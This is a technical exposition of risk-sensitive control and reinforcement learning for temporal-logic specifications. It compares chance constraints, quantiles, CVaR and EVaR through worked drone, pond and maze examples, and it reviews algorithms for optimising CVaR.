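Tubes and Gaussian margins require a model of the dynamics. A learner that has only episodes to work with usually handles the constraint with a Lagrange multiplier, a number λ ≥ 0 that sets a price on reliability. It maximises

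E[ρ] + λ·(p − (1 − δ)).

For a fixed λ, this is equivalent to rewarding each episode with its robustness, plus λ if it succeeds. During training, the learner raises λ when the policy's satisfaction probability is below the required minimum and lowers λ when it is above.

For the drone, A has the highest total when λ is below 4.49, B when λ is between 4.49 and 5.5, and C above that. With a 0.95 minimum, a learner that finds the best controller for each λ keeps switching between A and B. While it uses A, it falls short of the minimum, so λ rises past 4.49. It then switches to B and exceeds the minimum, so λ falls again. Over a long training run it uses A about 4/9 of the time, which reproduces the best mixture. But the policy at the end of training is either A or B, and if it is A, it misses the minimum.

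Bartocci and colleagues used a simpler method, a fixed penalty, to tune the Schlögl system. They maximised its mean robustness minus a penalty proportional to the shortfall whenever p fell below 0.75. They varied the rate of one reaction between 50 and 1,000 and estimated p and the mean robustness from 100 simulated runs per setting. In ten repetitions, the search tried about 34 settings on average and always ended close to the upper limit of 1,000. The average result had p = 1 and a mean robustness of 348.97, compared with −53.15 at the original setting.

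The constraint didn't change this answer, because the setting with the highest mean already satisfied the requirement in every run. The experiment therefore doesn't show how well a penalty works when the two goals conflict, as they do for the drone. With a 0.95 minimum, A falls short by 0.05 but leads B by 0.404 in mean robustness. A penalty of less than 8.08 per unit of shortfall still selects A, and a designer can't know this threshold before training.

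Both methods depend on p, which is hard to improve by following gradients. The success indicator is 0 below ρ = 0 and 1 above it, so differentiating it through a simulator gives zero for almost every run, even though the derivative of ρ itself shows how to gain margin. Policy-gradient methods avoid this derivative by making the actions of successful episodes more likely, but they need a batch that contains both successes and failures. Controller B fails in 1% of landings, so 37% of batches of 100 contain no failures. Such a batch gives no information about how to prevent failures, and it also lowers λ without justification.

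One remedy is to replace the jump with a smooth curve such as 1/(1 + e^(−ρ/κ)), where κ sets its width. This gives useful gradients but changes the constraint. With κ = 10 cm, a landing with ρ = 0.3 counts as only 0.953 of a success. B scores 0.946 and C 0.948, so neither reaches 0.95, although both easily satisfy the original constraint. A narrower curve is more accurate, but its gradients are close to zero for most runs.

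Many safe-learning algorithms constrain an expected cost instead. Cloete, Vertovec and Abate (2025) object in *SPoRt* that this standard formulation limits the expected discounted cost, while many applications need to limit the probability that a run violates the requirement. Discounting can make the difference large. With a discount factor of 0.99, a violation of cost 1 at step 200 adds only 0.134 to the discounted cost, so a limit of 0.05 would allow 37% of runs to fail if they all failed at that step. Applying an undiscounted cost to the first violation only, like the penalty described earlier for learning p, avoids this problem.

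Cloete and colleagues start from a policy that already satisfies the requirement reliably and limit how far training can move away from it. The new policy may make any action at most α times as likely as the original did. Any trajectory of T steps is then at most α^T times as likely as before, so if the original policy fails with probability at most ε, the new one fails with probability at most ε·α^T.

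They tested this on a simulated robot that had to reach a goal within 21 steps without entering a hazard, and they rewarded it for speed. The original policy failed in at most 0.9% of episodes. The guaranteed limit on the failure probability rises to about 10% at α = 1.12 and reaches 100% near α = 1.25, where it guarantees nothing. Measured results were much better, with 1,000 test episodes implying a satisfaction probability of at least about 97.5% for every α up to 1.25. For the policies trained under the restriction, this held even at α = 100. The original policy gets the same figure from 1,000 episodes, so the remaining 2.5% reflects the small sample more than any loss of safety.

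Episodes became only slightly shorter at α = 1.12, where the guarantee was still informative. The average successful episode fell from 14.0 steps to 13.7, compared with 12.0 at α = 100. The bound grows quickly with episode length because it assumes that every step raises the probability of failure as much as possible.

### Just inside the boundary

A fourth landing controller, D, always touches down 0.99 m from the centre. Its robustness is 0.01 and its satisfaction probability is 1. A learner that maximises p gains nothing by landing closer to the centre, and a learner that minimises flight time may well arrive at D, since flying further in takes longer. Aksaray and colleagues' probability learner behaved similarly, usually stopping just inside its target region.

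D is a poor choice if the real drone differs slightly from the simulated one. Renganathan proves a bound on how much such a difference can change the satisfaction probability. Let p be the probability in the model and p′ the probability in the real system, and let Δ be the largest gap between the two trajectories during a run. For any η > 0,

|p − p′| ≤ P(|ρ| ≤ C·η) + P(Δ > η),

where ρ is the robustness in the model and C is the constant from the earlier perturbation bound. If the trajectories differ by at most η, the robustness differs by at most C·η. Only runs that were already that close to zero can then change from success to failure or back.

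For the drone, C = 1. If the real touchdown is never more than 5 cm from the simulated one, B keeps its satisfaction probability of 0.99, because none of its landings has a robustness between −0.05 and 0.05. All of D's landings do, so the bound allows its satisfaction probability p to change by any amount. A steady 2 cm drift away from the centre would take p from 1 to 0, but a drift towards the centre would leave it at 1. When many runs lie near ρ = 0, a small error can change the satisfaction probability a lot, but whether it does depends on the direction of the error.

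### Asking for a margin

A designer can rule out controllers like D by requiring a margin r:

P(ρ ≥ r) ≥ 1 − δ.

In terms of the quantile, the condition is now q ≥ r. If the model's error never changes ρ by more than r, every run that reaches this margin in simulation also succeeds in reality, and the real satisfaction probability is at least 1 − δ. If the error sometimes changes ρ by more than r, the guarantee falls by at most the probability of such a change. The margin should therefore be based on a measured error, such as that of the drone's positioning system, and the predicates should be in units that can express that error.

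Any method for the original constraint also works with the margin r. The designer first removes every "not" from the formula by reversing the inequalities inside the predicates, and then subtracts r from every predicate function. This lowers the minima and maxima by r too, so the robustness of the whole formula becomes ρ − r.

A small increase in the margin r can make the constraint impossible to meet. B and C both land with ρ = 0.3 when they succeed, so they meet a 0.95 minimum for any r up to 0.3. At r = 0.31, their probabilities drop to zero and A's is only 0.9, from its perfect landings, so no controller or mixture meets the constraint. Real controllers have more varied landings and a less sudden drop, but computing P(ρ ≥ r) for several values of r before choosing one is still worthwhile.

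The same idea works for timing. Wang and colleagues trained a policy to maximise the probability that a run still satisfies the requirement after a given delay. When the task was to reach a region, 96.3% of test runs would still have satisfied the requirement after a two-step delay, only slightly fewer than with no delay. When the task was to visit regions repeatedly, a one-step delay lowered the rate by almost ten percentage points, to 55.0%. The robot had to return to each region every few steps, which left it little time to spare.

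A designer who has no measured error from which to set r can instead fix δ and maximize r. The objective is then the δ-quantile of robustness.

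## Measuring the worst cases: quantiles and conditional value-at-risk of robustness

At δ = 0.05, the δ-quantile of robustness (the highest level that at least 95% of runs reach) is −2.0 for landing controller A, because only 90% of A's landings exceed that. For B and C it is 0.3, the margin of their successful landings. B misses the pad in 1% of landings and C in 0.5%, both less than the 5% that the quantile excludes, so the quantile is the same whether they miss by 10 cm or 6 m.

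Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) is the average robustness over the worst fraction δ of runs. B's worst 5% of landings are the 1% that miss and another 4% that succeed with ρ = 0.3, so its CVaR is

(0.01 × (−0.1) + 0.04 × 0.3) / 0.05 = 0.22.

| Controller | E[ρ] | p | 5% quantile | 5% CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.700 | 0.90 | −2.0 | −2.0 |
| B | 0.296 | 0.99 | 0.3 | 0.22 |
| C | 0.2685 | 0.995 | 0.3 | −0.33 |

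CVaR picks B, which neither the mean nor the satisfaction probability ranks first.

A formula due to Rockafellar and Uryasev gives CVaR without sorting the runs:

CVaR_δ(ρ) = max over t of { t − (1/δ)·E[max(t − ρ, 0)] }.

The expectation is the average shortfall below a trial level t. A small increase in t raises the first term by the same amount, but also raises the shortfall in every run below t. The expression therefore grows with t while P(ρ < t) is less than δ, and peaks at the δ-quantile. For C, t = 0.3 gives 0.3 − 20 × 0.005 × 6.3 = −0.33. Training algorithms use this formula because it turns CVaR into an ordinary average with one extra number to optimise.

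Most papers work with a cost Z = −ρ, where high values are bad. The formula then becomes

CVaR_δ(Z) = min over t of { t + (1/δ)·E[max(Z − t, 0)] } = −CVaR_δ(ρ),

and C's −0.33 becomes a cost of 0.33. The labels for the tail also differ. Chapman and colleagues label the worst twentieth of runs 0.05, as do Akella, Dixit and colleagues (2024), in *Risk-Aware Robotics*, a survey of such measures. Lindemann and colleagues label the same tail 0.95. Entering 0.95 as δ in the formulas above would average over all but the best 5% of landings and give C a value of 0.27, practically its mean.

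### From CVaR to a satisfaction probability

If CVaR_δ(ρ) ≥ 0, then p ≥ 1 − δ. This holds because if more than a fraction δ of runs failed, the worst fraction δ would all have negative robustness, and their average, CVaR_δ(ρ), would be negative.

The converse is false, since C succeeds in more than 95% of landings (99.5%) but has a CVaR of −0.33. At the same failure rate, its CVaR would reach zero only if its misses were at most 3.7 m from the centre of the pad (ρ = −2.7) instead of 7 m.

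*A Risk-Sensitive Finite-Time Reachability Approach for Safety of Stochastic Dynamic Systems* (Chapman, Lacotte and colleagues, 2019) uses this implication to turn CVaR into a safety guarantee. Its lemma also counts runs that exactly touch the boundary as failures, which requires a strict inequality. In the paper's example, a pond overflows once the water reaches 5 feet. If the water peaks at exactly 5 feet in every storm, the CVaR is zero and the pond overflows every time.

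How much CVaR adds to a chance constraint depends on the shape of the distribution. If ρ is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the 5% quantile is non-negative when the mean is at least 1.64σ, and the 5% CVaR is non-negative when the mean is at least 2.06σ. The second condition is equivalent to p ≥ 0.98, so for normally distributed robustness a CVaR constraint is a chance constraint with a smaller δ. For skewed distributions like C's, the two constraints differ by more than the choice of δ.

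### An axiomatic case for CVaR

In *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, Majumdar and Pavone (2017) propose six axioms for measuring risk in a way that falls between considering only the average outcome and considering only the worst. Few passengers would accept a car that was only assured not to crash on average, and a car designed only for the worst case would never drive. The authors imagine an agency that certifies robots and makes each owner deposit enough money to cover possible damage. The size of the deposit measures the risk, and the axioms are conditions that any sensible rule for setting it must satisfy. Four of the six define what finance calls a coherent risk measure.

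- Monotonicity: if one robot costs at least as much as another in every outcome, its deposit is at least as large.
- Translation invariance: a fixed extra cost raises the deposit by exactly that cost.
- Positive homogeneity: doubling every cost doubles the deposit.
- Subadditivity: the deposit for two robots together is at most the sum of their separate deposits.

The remaining two axioms require the deposit to depend only on the probability distribution of the costs, and allow no discount for two robots whose costs always rise and fall together.

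The quantile is not subadditive, meaning that its value for two systems together can exceed the sum of its values for each alone. Suppose that two drones each need a $1,000 repair on 4% of days, independently of each other. At δ = 0.05, a deposit set by the quantile is $0 for each drone alone but $1,000 for the pair, because at least one of them needs a repair on 7.8% of days. A deposit set by CVaR is $800 for each drone alone and $1,032 for the pair, which is less than the $1,600 total for the two separately.

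Some other familiar measures violate monotonicity. *Control Design for Risk-Based Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* gives the mean combined with the variance or the standard deviation as examples. A drone that has ρ = 0.3 in half its landings and ρ = 1 in the rest never does worse than one that always has ρ = 0.3. But its mean minus two standard deviations is −0.05, compared with 0.3 for the other drone, so this measure ranks it lower.

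CVaR satisfies all six axioms. Similar reasoning influenced financial regulation. Majumdar and Pavone report that in 2014 the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision replaced value-at-risk with CVaR in its guidelines for market risk.

However, the mean and the worst case satisfy the axioms too, so the axioms alone don't justify choosing CVaR. They exclude some measures but don't determine how cautious to be. Subadditivity is also easier to justify for money than for robustness, because repair bills add up, whereas STL combines the parts of a requirement with minima and maxima.

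### Reweighted probabilities and entropic value-at-risk

Any coherent risk measure is a worst-case mean over a set of alternative probability distributions. For CVaR, Chapman and colleagues give this set as all distributions that make no outcome more than 1/δ times as likely as under the original distribution.

At δ = 0.05, the limit is a factor of 20. The worst alternative for B raises its share of misses from 1% to 20%, which gives a mean of 0.2 × (−0.1) + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.22. For C, it raises the share from 0.5% to 10%, which gives a mean of −0.33. A designer can therefore read CVaR as the mean robustness if the simulator underestimated the rate of bad landings by a factor of 20. CVaR does not account for kinds of failure that never occur in the simulator.

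Entropic value-at-risk (EVaR) limits the alternatives by their relative entropy, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. In terms of robustness, it is the largest value (or the limit, if no z attains it) of

−(1/z)·log(E[e^(−zρ)] / δ)

over all z > 0. For a fixed z, this is the certainty equivalent behind the exponential "always" reward, minus log(1/δ)/z. Akella and colleagues give the ordering, which for robustness reads

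EVaR_δ(ρ) ≤ CVaR_δ(ρ) ≤ δ-quantile of ρ.

A non-negative EVaR therefore also guarantees p ≥ 1 − δ, but it is a stricter condition. At δ = 0.05, the EVaR is −2.0 for A, about −0.007 for B and about −4.0 for C, so even B falls just short of zero. For B, the worst distribution within the entropy limit raises the share of misses from 1% to 77%.

Chapman and colleagues' computable bound on CVaR has the same form as EVaR, but it uses one fixed z and sums exponentials over time instead of taking the worst point in time. It is therefore at least as conservative as EVaR.

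### A risk measure for every predicate

*Control Design for Risk-Based Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* introduced coherent risk measures into STL by applying one to each predicate function at each time and combining the results with the usual minima and maxima. The paper argues against chance constraints on the grounds that they are incoherent and can lead to undesirable decisions.

In its experiment, two simulated vehicles had to avoid an obstacle and stay close together, and one of them had to reach a goal. The risk bound was 0.1 for obstacle predicates and 0.5 for goal predicates. With these bounds, the vehicle reached the goal in 98 of 100 runs, compared with 16 of 100 for a controller that ignored the noise. This is good evidence for planning with noise in mind, but it doesn't test the argument for measuring how severe violations are. The experiment used a chance constraint on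 each predicate under every distribution with the given mean and covariance, which doesn't account for severity.

*Belief Space Planning for Risk Signal Temporal Logic via Mixed-Integer Convex Programming* (Han, Verhagen and colleagues, 2026) still measures risk at the level of predicates. It uses the lower quantile of each predicate function for a robot that is unsure of its own position. The uncertainty is Gaussian, so the quantile is the expected margin minus a multiple of the standard deviation. The robot can raise the quantile by moving further from the boundary or by going where its sensors are more accurate. In simulations it detours to such places, although nothing in the objective rewards exploration.

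Predicate-level risk can understate the risk of a whole formula. The robustness of an "and" never exceeds that of any of its parts, so by monotonicity its CVaR never exceeds the smallest CVaR among the parts, and it can be much lower. Suppose a robot passes two obstacles, each with a margin of 0.3 in 98% of runs and −0.3 in the other 2%, and never hits both in the same run. Each obstacle has a 5% CVaR of 0.06, which looks safe, but the whole run fails 4% of the time and has a 5% CVaR of −0.18. For "or" and "eventually" the inequality reverses, and predicate-level risk can overstate the risk of the formula. The coherence of CVaR doesn't correct either error, because it concerns sums, while these operators take minima and maxima.

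### A risk measure for the whole formula

The alternative is to compute one robustness value per trajectory and apply the risk measure to the distribution of those values. *STL Robustness Risk over Discrete-Time Stochastic Processes* (Lindemann, Matni and Pappas, 2022) defines the STL robustness risk this way. Each trajectory's value is its distance to the nearest trajectory that violates the formula, and a smaller distance counts as a larger loss.

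If the δ-quantile of the distance is r, then with probability at least 1 − δ the safe tube around the trajectory has a radius of at least r. In the capacitor example that Lindemann and colleagues use, the voltage must stay below 1 from second 2 onwards, and the 10% quantile is about 0.38. In at least 90% of cases, the voltage could therefore differ from the model by any amount less than 0.38 at every instant and still meet the requirement. This margin is useful when the initial charge is uncertain.

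In practice, both papers use the usual ρ in place of the exact distance. Since ρ never exceeds that distance, this can overstate the risk but never understate it, for any monotone risk measure.

Replacing the exact distance with ρ also makes the measure depend on how deep a violation is. The exact distance is zero for every failed run. Lindemann, Matni and Pappas chose this deliberately, because they want to measure how firmly a trajectory satisfies the formula, and a negative ρ measures how firmly the trajectory violates it. For the landing drone, the choice changes which controller ranks first. With every miss scored as 0, the 5% CVaR is 0.24 for B and 0.27 for C, so C ranks first. With ρ, it is 0.22 for B and −0.33 for C, so B ranks first. The values from ρ are correct lower bounds, but ranking controllers by them treats the depth of a violation as important.

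The same paper returns to the robot with six candidate paths and makes the positions of the two forbidden regions uncertain. The next table shows its results, converted to robustness. Each entry is a lower bound on the δ-quantile with 99.9% confidence, computed from 6,500 samples.

| Path | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.05 | δ = 0.025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.336 | −0.395 | −0.539 |
| 2 | −0.162 | −0.220 | −0.336 |
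| 3 | 0.170 | 0.121 | 0.008 |
| 4 | 0.249 | 0.249 | 0.190 |
| 5 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.149 |
| 6 | 0.249 | 0.249 | 0.249 |

Paths 4, 5 and 6 look the same until δ falls to 0.025, where path 6 is clearly the safest. Even there, the true quantiles may not differ, because the method allows for sampling error by moving 2.4 percentage points further into the tail. The last column therefore in effect gives the robustness that all but five of the 6,500 samples reached. The three paths do differ, but only in very rare outcomes, which don't affect the quantile at any ordinary δ.

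### Safe starting states

For requirements of the form "always stay inside a region K", Chapman and colleagues use CVaR to test starting states. They score each moment by how far the state is outside K and take the highest score during the run as the worst violation. This equals −ρ, where ρ is the robustness of the "always" formula. The risk-sensitive safe set for a level δ and a tolerance r contains every starting state from which some policy keeps the CVaR of the worst violation at or below r. Equivalently, that policy keeps CVaR_δ(ρ) at or above −r.

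The 5-foot pond shows how this differs from older definitions. Suppose the pond has no valve, and 96% of storms raise the water by 1 foot while 4% raise it by 3 feet. The highest safe starting level depends on the criterion.

| Criterion | Highest safe level |
|---|---|
| No overflow in any storm | 2.0 feet |
| 5% CVaR of the worst violation at most 0 | 2.4 feet |
| No overflow in at least 95% of storms | 4.0 feet |

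If the water starts just under 4 feet, a large storm sends it almost 2 feet over the top, but the probability criterion is still met because such storms are rare enough. If it starts at 2.4 feet, the same storm causes an overflow of 0.4 feet. Raising the tolerance r to 0.5 feet raises the CVaR limit to 2.9 feet.

Chapman and colleagues developed the method because the first criterion assumes the most harmful weather, even though most storms cause no major flood. The third criterion is a special case of their definition, because if every violation scores 1 and every safe run scores 0, the CVaR with δ = 1 is the probability of a violation. Their criterion also applies to the worst moment of the whole run, whereas an earlier method limited the CVaR at each time step separately.

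The designer still has to decide how to score states inside K. In one example, a thermostat must keep a temperature between 20 and 21 °C, and the score is lowest at 20.5 °C to favour the middle of the range. In another, a stormwater system scores zero whenever its tanks don't overflow, so that it can use their full capacity without penalty. With the second kind of scoring, no run scores below zero, so safe runs can't offset violations in the average, and the CVaR meets r = 0 only if violations have probability zero. For the pond, this lowers the safe level from 2.4 feet to the worst-case 2.0 feet. A less strict limit requires a positive tolerance r.

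### Objections

Like the mean, CVaR depends on how the designer scores margins. Lindemann and colleagues clip ρ to a range [a, b] to obtain confidence bounds, and consider this harmless in most applications because a run below a < 0 has already failed. For the drone, however, C ranks above B if a > −0.5, because C's 7 m misses then count as moderate ones.

A wide range is expensive, however. Estimating the 5% CVaR from N runs with confidence 1 − c requires an allowance for sampling error of

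√(5·log(3/c) / (N·δ)) · (b − a).

For 95% confidence and an allowance of 10 cm, this takes about 2 million landings if ρ ranges from −6 to 1, and about 164,000 if the designer clips ρ at −1.

The best reply to the objection about scoring is to convert margins into damage before computing CVaR. Majumdar and Pavone assume that costs are expressed in money, and Lindemann and colleagues allow any increasing cost function of −ρ. Whether missing the pad by 6 m is worse than missing it by 10 cm then depends on what is beside the pad, such as a road or a lawn. Someone still has to estimate the damage, but that estimate can be checked against evidence.

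CVaR can also be needlessly strict. If any miss destroys the drone, severity is irrelevant and C is the best controller, yet CVaR still penalises C for how severe its misses are. Majumdar and Pavone themselves consider chance constraints suitable for yes-or-no events such as collisions. Even where severity matters, a CVaR constraint can reduce mean robustness substantially. Requiring a non-negative 5% CVaR instead of the 95% chance constraint cuts A's share of the best random mixture with B from 4/9 of flights to about 1/20, and the mean robustness from 0.476 to 0.316.

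Another objection is that CVaR doesn't depend on outcomes above the tail. If the best 95% of B's landings were dead centre instead of 70 cm out, its 5% CVaR would still be 0.22. Akella and colleagues define a tail risk measure as one that gives the same value to any two distributions with the same worst fraction δ. They count EVaR among these measures, but it doesn't quite fit the definition, since moving those landings to the centre would raise B's EVaR from about −0.007 to 0.10. A designer who also cares about ordinary landings can maximise the mean subject to a minimum CVaR, as in the mixture of A and B.

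Finally, no calculation determines δ. Chapman and colleagues leave the choice to the decision-maker, call 0.05 and 0.01 typical, and compute results for values from 0.99 down to 0.001. CVaR changes gradually with δ, while A's quantile drops from 1.0 at δ = 0.1 to −2.0 for δ just below 0.1. People who disagree about δ may also agree on the controller, because B has the highest CVaR of the three for every δ below about 0.42, and A has the highest above that. The order of A and C is more sensitive to δ. C has the higher CVaR of the two at δ = 0.05, but A does at δ = 0.01, where C's CVaR falls to −2.85.

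## Training a policy on its worst cases

Each episode contributes to mean robustness independently of the others, but CVaR at level δ averages only the worst fraction δ of the episodes that the policy produces. The best next action for CVaR can therefore depend on how the episode has gone so far, even when the best action for mean robustness does not.

### One place, two best actions

A delivery drone may use at most 10% of its battery on a flight with two legs, so ρ is 10 minus the percentage it uses. The first leg uses 2%, but in 5% of flights a headwind raises this to 9%. For the second leg, the drone can take a sheltered route, which always uses 5%, or an open route, which uses 2% with probability 0.9 and 12% with probability 0.1.

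| Route after a calm first leg | Route after a headwind | E[ρ] | 5% CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | Open | 4.65 | −4.7 |
| Open | Sheltered | 4.55 | −4.0 |
| Sheltered | Sheltered | 2.65 | −4.0 |
| Sheltered | Open | 2.75 | −2.0 |

The open route uses 3% on average, so a drone that maximises the mean always takes it and never needs to check its battery. For CVaR, the best route depends on the first leg. After a calm start, the sheltered route guarantees ρ = 3, while one flight in ten fails on the open route. After a headwind, the flight exceeds the limit on either route and is among the worst 5%. CVaR is an ordinary average over those flights, so the drone should take the open route, which uses less on average.

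A policy that takes the drone's position as input, but not its battery level, has to treat both cases alike. Its best achievable CVaR is −4, and choosing routes at random doesn't improve it.

### Fixing a threshold first

The standard remedy is to add the reward collected so far to the state. Muni, Taboga and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity*, credit it to Bäuerle and Ott (2011). It starts from the threshold formula for CVaR and maximises over policies π as well:

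max over π of CVaR_δ(ρ) = max over t of { t − (1/δ)·min over π of E[max(t − ρ, 0)] }.

Both searches look for a maximum, so their order doesn't matter, and the search over policies can come first. For a fixed threshold t, it is an ordinary problem with an expected penalty:

1. Choose a threshold t.
2. Add the total reward so far to the state. For the drone, this is the battery it has used.
3. Charge the policy max(t − ρ, 0) at the end of the episode and nothing before that. Find the policy with the smallest expected charge.
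4. Compute t minus the expected charge divided by δ. Repeat for other thresholds and keep the best.

With t = 6, the drone takes the open route in every case, and the expected charge of 1.35 gives a result of 6 − 20 × 1.35 = −21. With t = 3, the best policy is the one in the last row of the table, and its expected charge of 0.25 gives 3 − 20 × 0.25 = −2. With t = −4, the drone can avoid any charge, but the result is only −4. The search therefore settles on t = 3 or another value down to −1, all of which give −2.

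*Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Ni and Lai, 2026) points out that random actions can't reduce the expected charge for a fixed threshold, so a deterministic policy is enough if it takes the enlarged state as input.

### The algorithm for an "always" formula

The robustness of an "always" formula is a minimum, so the running minimum m, which the learner already needs for the mean, replaces the accumulated reward. Chapman, Fauß and Smith (2021), in *On Optimizing the Conditional Value-at-Risk of a Maximum Cost*, prove that this works for minimising the CVaR of the highest cost during a run, which is the same problem with the signs reversed. They assume bounded, continuous costs, continuous dynamics and a compact set of actions, and they solve a separate dynamic program for each threshold.

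A single program is enough. The shortfall max(t − ρ, 0) equals t − min(t, ρ), and min(t, ρ) is the final value of the running minimum m when its starting value is capped at t. Minimising the expected shortfall is therefore the same as maximising mean robustness from the capped starting value. With margin h and horizon T, the algorithm is as follows.

1. Set V_T(s, m) = m for every state s and running minimum m.
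2. For each earlier step k, going backwards, compute V_k(s, m) = max over a of E[V_{k+1}(s′, min(m, h(s′)))] and store the best action.
3. For the start state s₀ and a range of thresholds t, compute t − (1/δ)·(t − V₀(s₀, min(t, h(s₀)))).
4. Take the threshold with the highest result, start m at min(t, h(s₀)), and follow the stored actions.

Suppose a robot with a starting margin of 1 metre can take a narrow passage or a wide detour. In the passage, its lowest margin is 0.8 metres in 96% of runs and −0.4 metres in the rest. On the detour, it is always 0.3 metres. When m starts at 0.8, the passage has the higher mean, 0.752, from which step 3 gives −0.16 for δ = 0.05 and 0.704 for δ = 0.5. When m starts at 0.3, the detour is better, and step 3 gives 0.3 for both risk levels. The robot should therefore take the detour at δ = 0.05 and the passage at δ = 0.5. Both choices can be computed from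 the same table of values, and the preferred route changes at δ = 0.096.

For "eventually", the dynamic program still includes the final penalty, which depends on the threshold t, so each threshold needs its own backward pass. Once the running maximum reaches t, the robot's later actions don't affect the penalty.

Both versions are hard to apply to large systems. Chapman and colleagues acknowledge that dynamic programming with an enlarged state scales poorly, and their example is a stormwater system with only two tanks.

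### Applying CVaR afresh at every step

An easier method replaces the average over next states with a risk measure, so that the value of a state is its reward plus the CVaR of the next state's value. This method needs neither a threshold nor the accumulated reward. *Stochastic Approximation for Risk-aware Markov Decision Processes* (2018) gives the general recursion for this step-by-step, or nested, risk.

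The nested method also optimizes something other than the 5% CVaR of the whole flight. After a headwind, the worst 5% of outcomes on the delivery drone's open route all have ρ = −11, compared with −4 on the sheltered route. The nested method therefore chooses the sheltered route, which gives a 5% CVaR of −4 for the whole flight, although another plan achieves −2. It would score that better plan at −11, the average over the worst 5% of the worst 5% of flights, or one flight in 400.

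Static CVaR, which applies to the whole episode, allows an adversary to make any trajectory at most 1/δ times as likely. *Adversarial Diffusion for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes this as a budget for the whole trajectory rather than for each time step. Nested CVaR renews the budget at every step, so at δ = 0.05, ten steps allow a factor of 20¹⁰, or about 10 trillion, instead of 20. Muni and colleagues describe the resulting policies as harder to interpret and often too conservative.

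The advantage of nested risk over static CVaR is that the plan stays optimal by its own standard as the episode unfolds. Under static CVaR, the drone would abandon the open route if it recalculated its 5% CVaR after a headwind. To follow the original plan, it has to keep the threshold set before take-off, which Chapman and colleagues call pre-commitment. They note that such plans can still perform well at later stages, particularly when the horizon is not too long.

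A third quantity is also called CVaR. Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Run Conditional Value at Risk Reinforcement Learning*, minimise the CVaR of the cost of a single step once the system has settled into steady operation. This measure is the same whether costly steps are isolated or clustered. That matters for an "always" requirement, because 100 violations cause only one failure if they all occur in the same episode, but 100 failures if each occurs in a different episode.

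### A popular shortcut that fails

The accumulated reward can take any value, so it is awkward to store on a grid. In 2015, Chow and colleagues proposed tracking the current risk level instead, which always lies between 0 and 1. This level shows how much of the adversary's budget remains. If the adversary makes a next state ξ times as likely, the risk level there changes from δ to δξ, and the remaining budget shrinks accordingly.

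This method correctly evaluates a fixed policy. When it searches for the best policy, however, it lets the controller choose an action after the adversary has divided the budget, although the controller should choose first. Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023) prove in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* that the two orders can give different answers, no matter how fine the grid is. Several published algorithms had relied on the answers being the same.

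The following example shows the error at δ = 0.5. A drone lands with ρ = 0.4 in half of its flights. The other half are windy, and its controller chooses between a steady landing with ρ = 0.1 and a gamble that gives ρ = 1 with probability 0.8 and ρ = −1 with probability 0.2. Always landing steadily gives a CVaR of 0.1, and always gambling gives 0.12, so the best possible CVaR is 0.12.

In the decomposition, the adversary puts a weight z on the windy flights, and the drone then picks the option with the higher value. The steady landing is worth 0.4 − 0.3z, and the gamble is worth 0.6z when z is at least 0.2. The adversary minimizes the higher of the two by choosing z = 4/9, where both equal 0.267. The method therefore gives a value more than twice what any policy can achieve.

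Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, trace the failure to inconsistent assignments of risk levels. They construct a problem in which no single policy of this kind is optimal for every initial risk level, and they advise training a separate policy for each level of interest. The threshold method doesn't have this problem, because it can start from a different threshold for each δ and so choose different actions in the same place. Hau and colleagues confirm that their result doesn't affect methods based on accumulated reward, and they prove that a risk-level decomposition does work for the quantile.

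### Learning from the worst episodes

When a problem is too large for a grid, the usual choice is a policy gradient, which adjusts a neural network directly from sampled episodes. Mead, Costen and colleagues (2025), in *Return Capping*, give the version for CVaR that Tamar and colleagues introduced in 2015. The learner runs N episodes, finds the δ-quantile q of their scores, and moves the network's parameters in the direction

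(1/(δN)) · Σ (ρᵢ − q) · Σ ∇ log π(a | s),

where the first sum covers the episodes with ρᵢ ≤ q and the second covers the steps of each episode. Since ρᵢ − q is never positive, the update makes the actions in bad episodes less likely, and it does so most strongly for the worst ones.

This method suits STL because it needs only the final robustness of each episode, whatever the formula. But with 100 episodes and δ = 0.05, 95 contribute nothing to the tail average. The fifth-worst episode sets q, so its weight is zero and the policy learns from only four. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) puts the effective sample size of a CVaR estimate at δN, so a tail average based on 100 useful episodes requires 2,000 episodes in total.

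Discarding good episodes can also stop learning. Suppose that early in training the robot gets stuck at ρ = −1 in 94 of 100 episodes, and finds the door and reaches ρ = 0.4 in the other six. The worst five all have ρ = −1, which is also the quantile, so every weight is zero and the policy doesn't change. Even if the stuck runs differed slightly, the update would only compare them with each other and would leave out the six that worked. Greenberg and colleagues named this problem "blindness to success" in 2022. Such ties are likely in the small STL grids described earlier, one of which has only six distinct margins.

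Greenberg and colleagues start by maximising the mean, then gradually lower δ to its target. They also sample difficult conditions more often. This requires control over the environment's randomness, which may be possible in a simulator but rarely is on a physical robot. Mead and colleagues warn that the gradual approach can get stuck at the mean-maximising policy if the cautious policy is very different.

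### Capping good episodes instead of discarding them

Mead and colleagues keep every episode but cap its score at a level t, so the learner maximises E[min(ρ, t)]. They prove that if t is the δ-quantile of the score under a CVaR-optimal policy, every policy that maximises this capped mean is also CVaR-optimal. This follows from the threshold formula, which implies that any policy's CVaR is at least t − (1/δ)·(t − E[min(ρ, t)]), with equality for that CVaR-optimal policy. A policy that maximises the capped mean does at least as well on it as the CVaR-optimal policy, so its CVaR is at least as high too.

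The three landing controllers follow this pattern. B has the highest 5% CVaR, and capping ρ at 0.3, B's 5% quantile, ranked B first.

The right cap is unknown before training, so Mead and colleagues move the cap part of the way towards the current quantile after every update, but never below a chosen floor. The CVaR of any known policy is a safe floor, because it can't exceed the quantile of the best policy.

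The test environment is a maze where the short route to the goal passes a guard post. A guard is present in 20% of episodes and imposes a random penalty that averages 32, twice the reward for reaching the goal. The best policy for the 5% CVaR takes a longer route around the post. Each method was trained six times.

| Method | Safe route | Short route | Never learned to reach the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
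| Tail gradient | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Tail gradient with PPO | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Return capping | 6 | 0 | 0 |

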